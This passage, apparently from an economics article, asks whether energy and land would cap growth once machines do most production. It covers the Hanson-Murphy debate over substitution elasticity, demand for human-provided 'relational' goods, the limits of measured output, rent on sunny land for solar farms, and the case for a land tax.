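As *N* grows, energy's share of income stays constant at *a*, and *U*, the value people get, rises without limit even if *E* never changes. If *a* is 10%, a thousandfold rise in everything else raises *U* about 500-fold. Energy also becomes about 500 times as expensive relative to *U*, so no speculator can buy up the supply cheaply. Murphy mistakes such a price rise for mere inflation, which is a rise in all prices together.

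Hanson's reply shows that Murphy's argument fails logically, but it doesn't show that growth can continue, because Hanson assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If physics makes energy hard to replace, the elasticity is lower. Energy's share of the economy then rises towards 100%, instead of shrinking to nothing as Murphy describes, and growth stops because energy is too expensive. Murphy could therefore be right that output must stop growing soon after energy use does, though not for the reason he gives.

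Hanson himself doubts that growth can last forever. If better design alone made virtual worlds 4% more enjoyable every year, they would become a billion times better every 529 years. Someone who valued them that way would accept a gamble that offered a one-in-two-billion chance of the version from 529 years later and would otherwise halve their enjoyment, but people would refuse it. Murphy admits that life could keep improving for perhaps thousands of years without more energy, and only doubts that it could improve by 2% a year. Both are discussing timescales of centuries, and they disagree less than their argument suggests.

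### What would stay scarce

Whether energy becomes a bottleneck also depends on what people want to buy once machines can make almost anything. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks much spending could move to "relational" goods, which people value partly because a person provides them. In one of his experiments, people paid more for an art print when they believed a person had made it and it was the only copy. Telling them there were 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the human-made print but did not change the price of an AI-made one.

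If he is right, the limits on energy and land would matter less, because a conversation with a doctor uses little of either. But output would then grow slowly because the number of people is limited too. Hammond similarly argues that however much the machines produce, only people consume it, and they have 24 hours in a day.

Trammell expects otherwise, because new products could keep demand for machine-made goods rising, and with it the demand for energy. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that machines would soon provide all the horses, yurts and yogurt anybody could want, leaving people to spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, antibiotics and computers, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

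The new products may also make "output" a poor measure of what the Earth has to support. Trammell points out that no number of horses would give a Mongolian the life of a middle-class American, yet statisticians would record ten times as many horses as ten times the output. Official growth is an average of how fast the output of each good is growing, weighted by what people spend on it. Goods that become very abundant also become cheap, and then count for almost nothing in the average. So factories could multiply, and use more energy and land, while measured output grew slowly. Measured output could also grow quickly while energy and land use grew slowly, if people came to prefer new goods that take little energy.

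Some buyers may always want more. Patel notes that the richest people leave most of their wealth invested, so it pays for data centres rather than services such as dance. In the past, heirs and charities eventually spent such fortunes. If owners lived much longer, those who always reinvested would end up with most of the wealth, and their demand for energy and land would have no natural limit.

### Who would collect the rent

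When the supply of something can't grow, the gain from a higher price goes to whoever owns it. David Ricardo explained this for English farmland two centuries ago, and the same reasoning applies to solar farms. An acre of American solar panels produces about 350,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which sell for $14,000 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The landowner might receive $1,000 of that, and the rest pays for the equipment. If scarcity raised the price to 10 cents, the acre would earn $35,000. The panels would cost the same, so competition between builders would let the landowner charge about $22,000.

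In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, increasing all other inputs tenfold raises output 5.3-fold. Income rises 28-fold for owners of the fixed input and less than threefold for everyone else, leaving the owners with more than half of all income.

Sunny, empty land would gain far more value than the land most private owners hold today. Most privately owned land value is in housing, and Patel argues that a house is valuable mainly because it is close to other people, which machines won't much need. Governments own a lot of the sunny, empty land, including about 80% of Nevada, and countries such as Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Australia have more than they could use themselves. Nobody owns the sea beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, so countries would have to agree on who may cover it with panels. If governments limited waste heat, whoever received the quotas would get the same kind of income.

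People who own neither land nor shares would depend on wages, which could shrink if machines did most of the work. An old answer, associated with the 19th-century economist Henry George, is to tax land. One advantage is that nobody can respond to the tax by producing less land. Imas doubts that it would raise enough to support everyone after automation, and he is clearly right while land earns only 5% of income, as it does now. But if a shortage of land halted growth, land's share could pass 50%. A land tax would then raise the most money, and could pay for a great deal.
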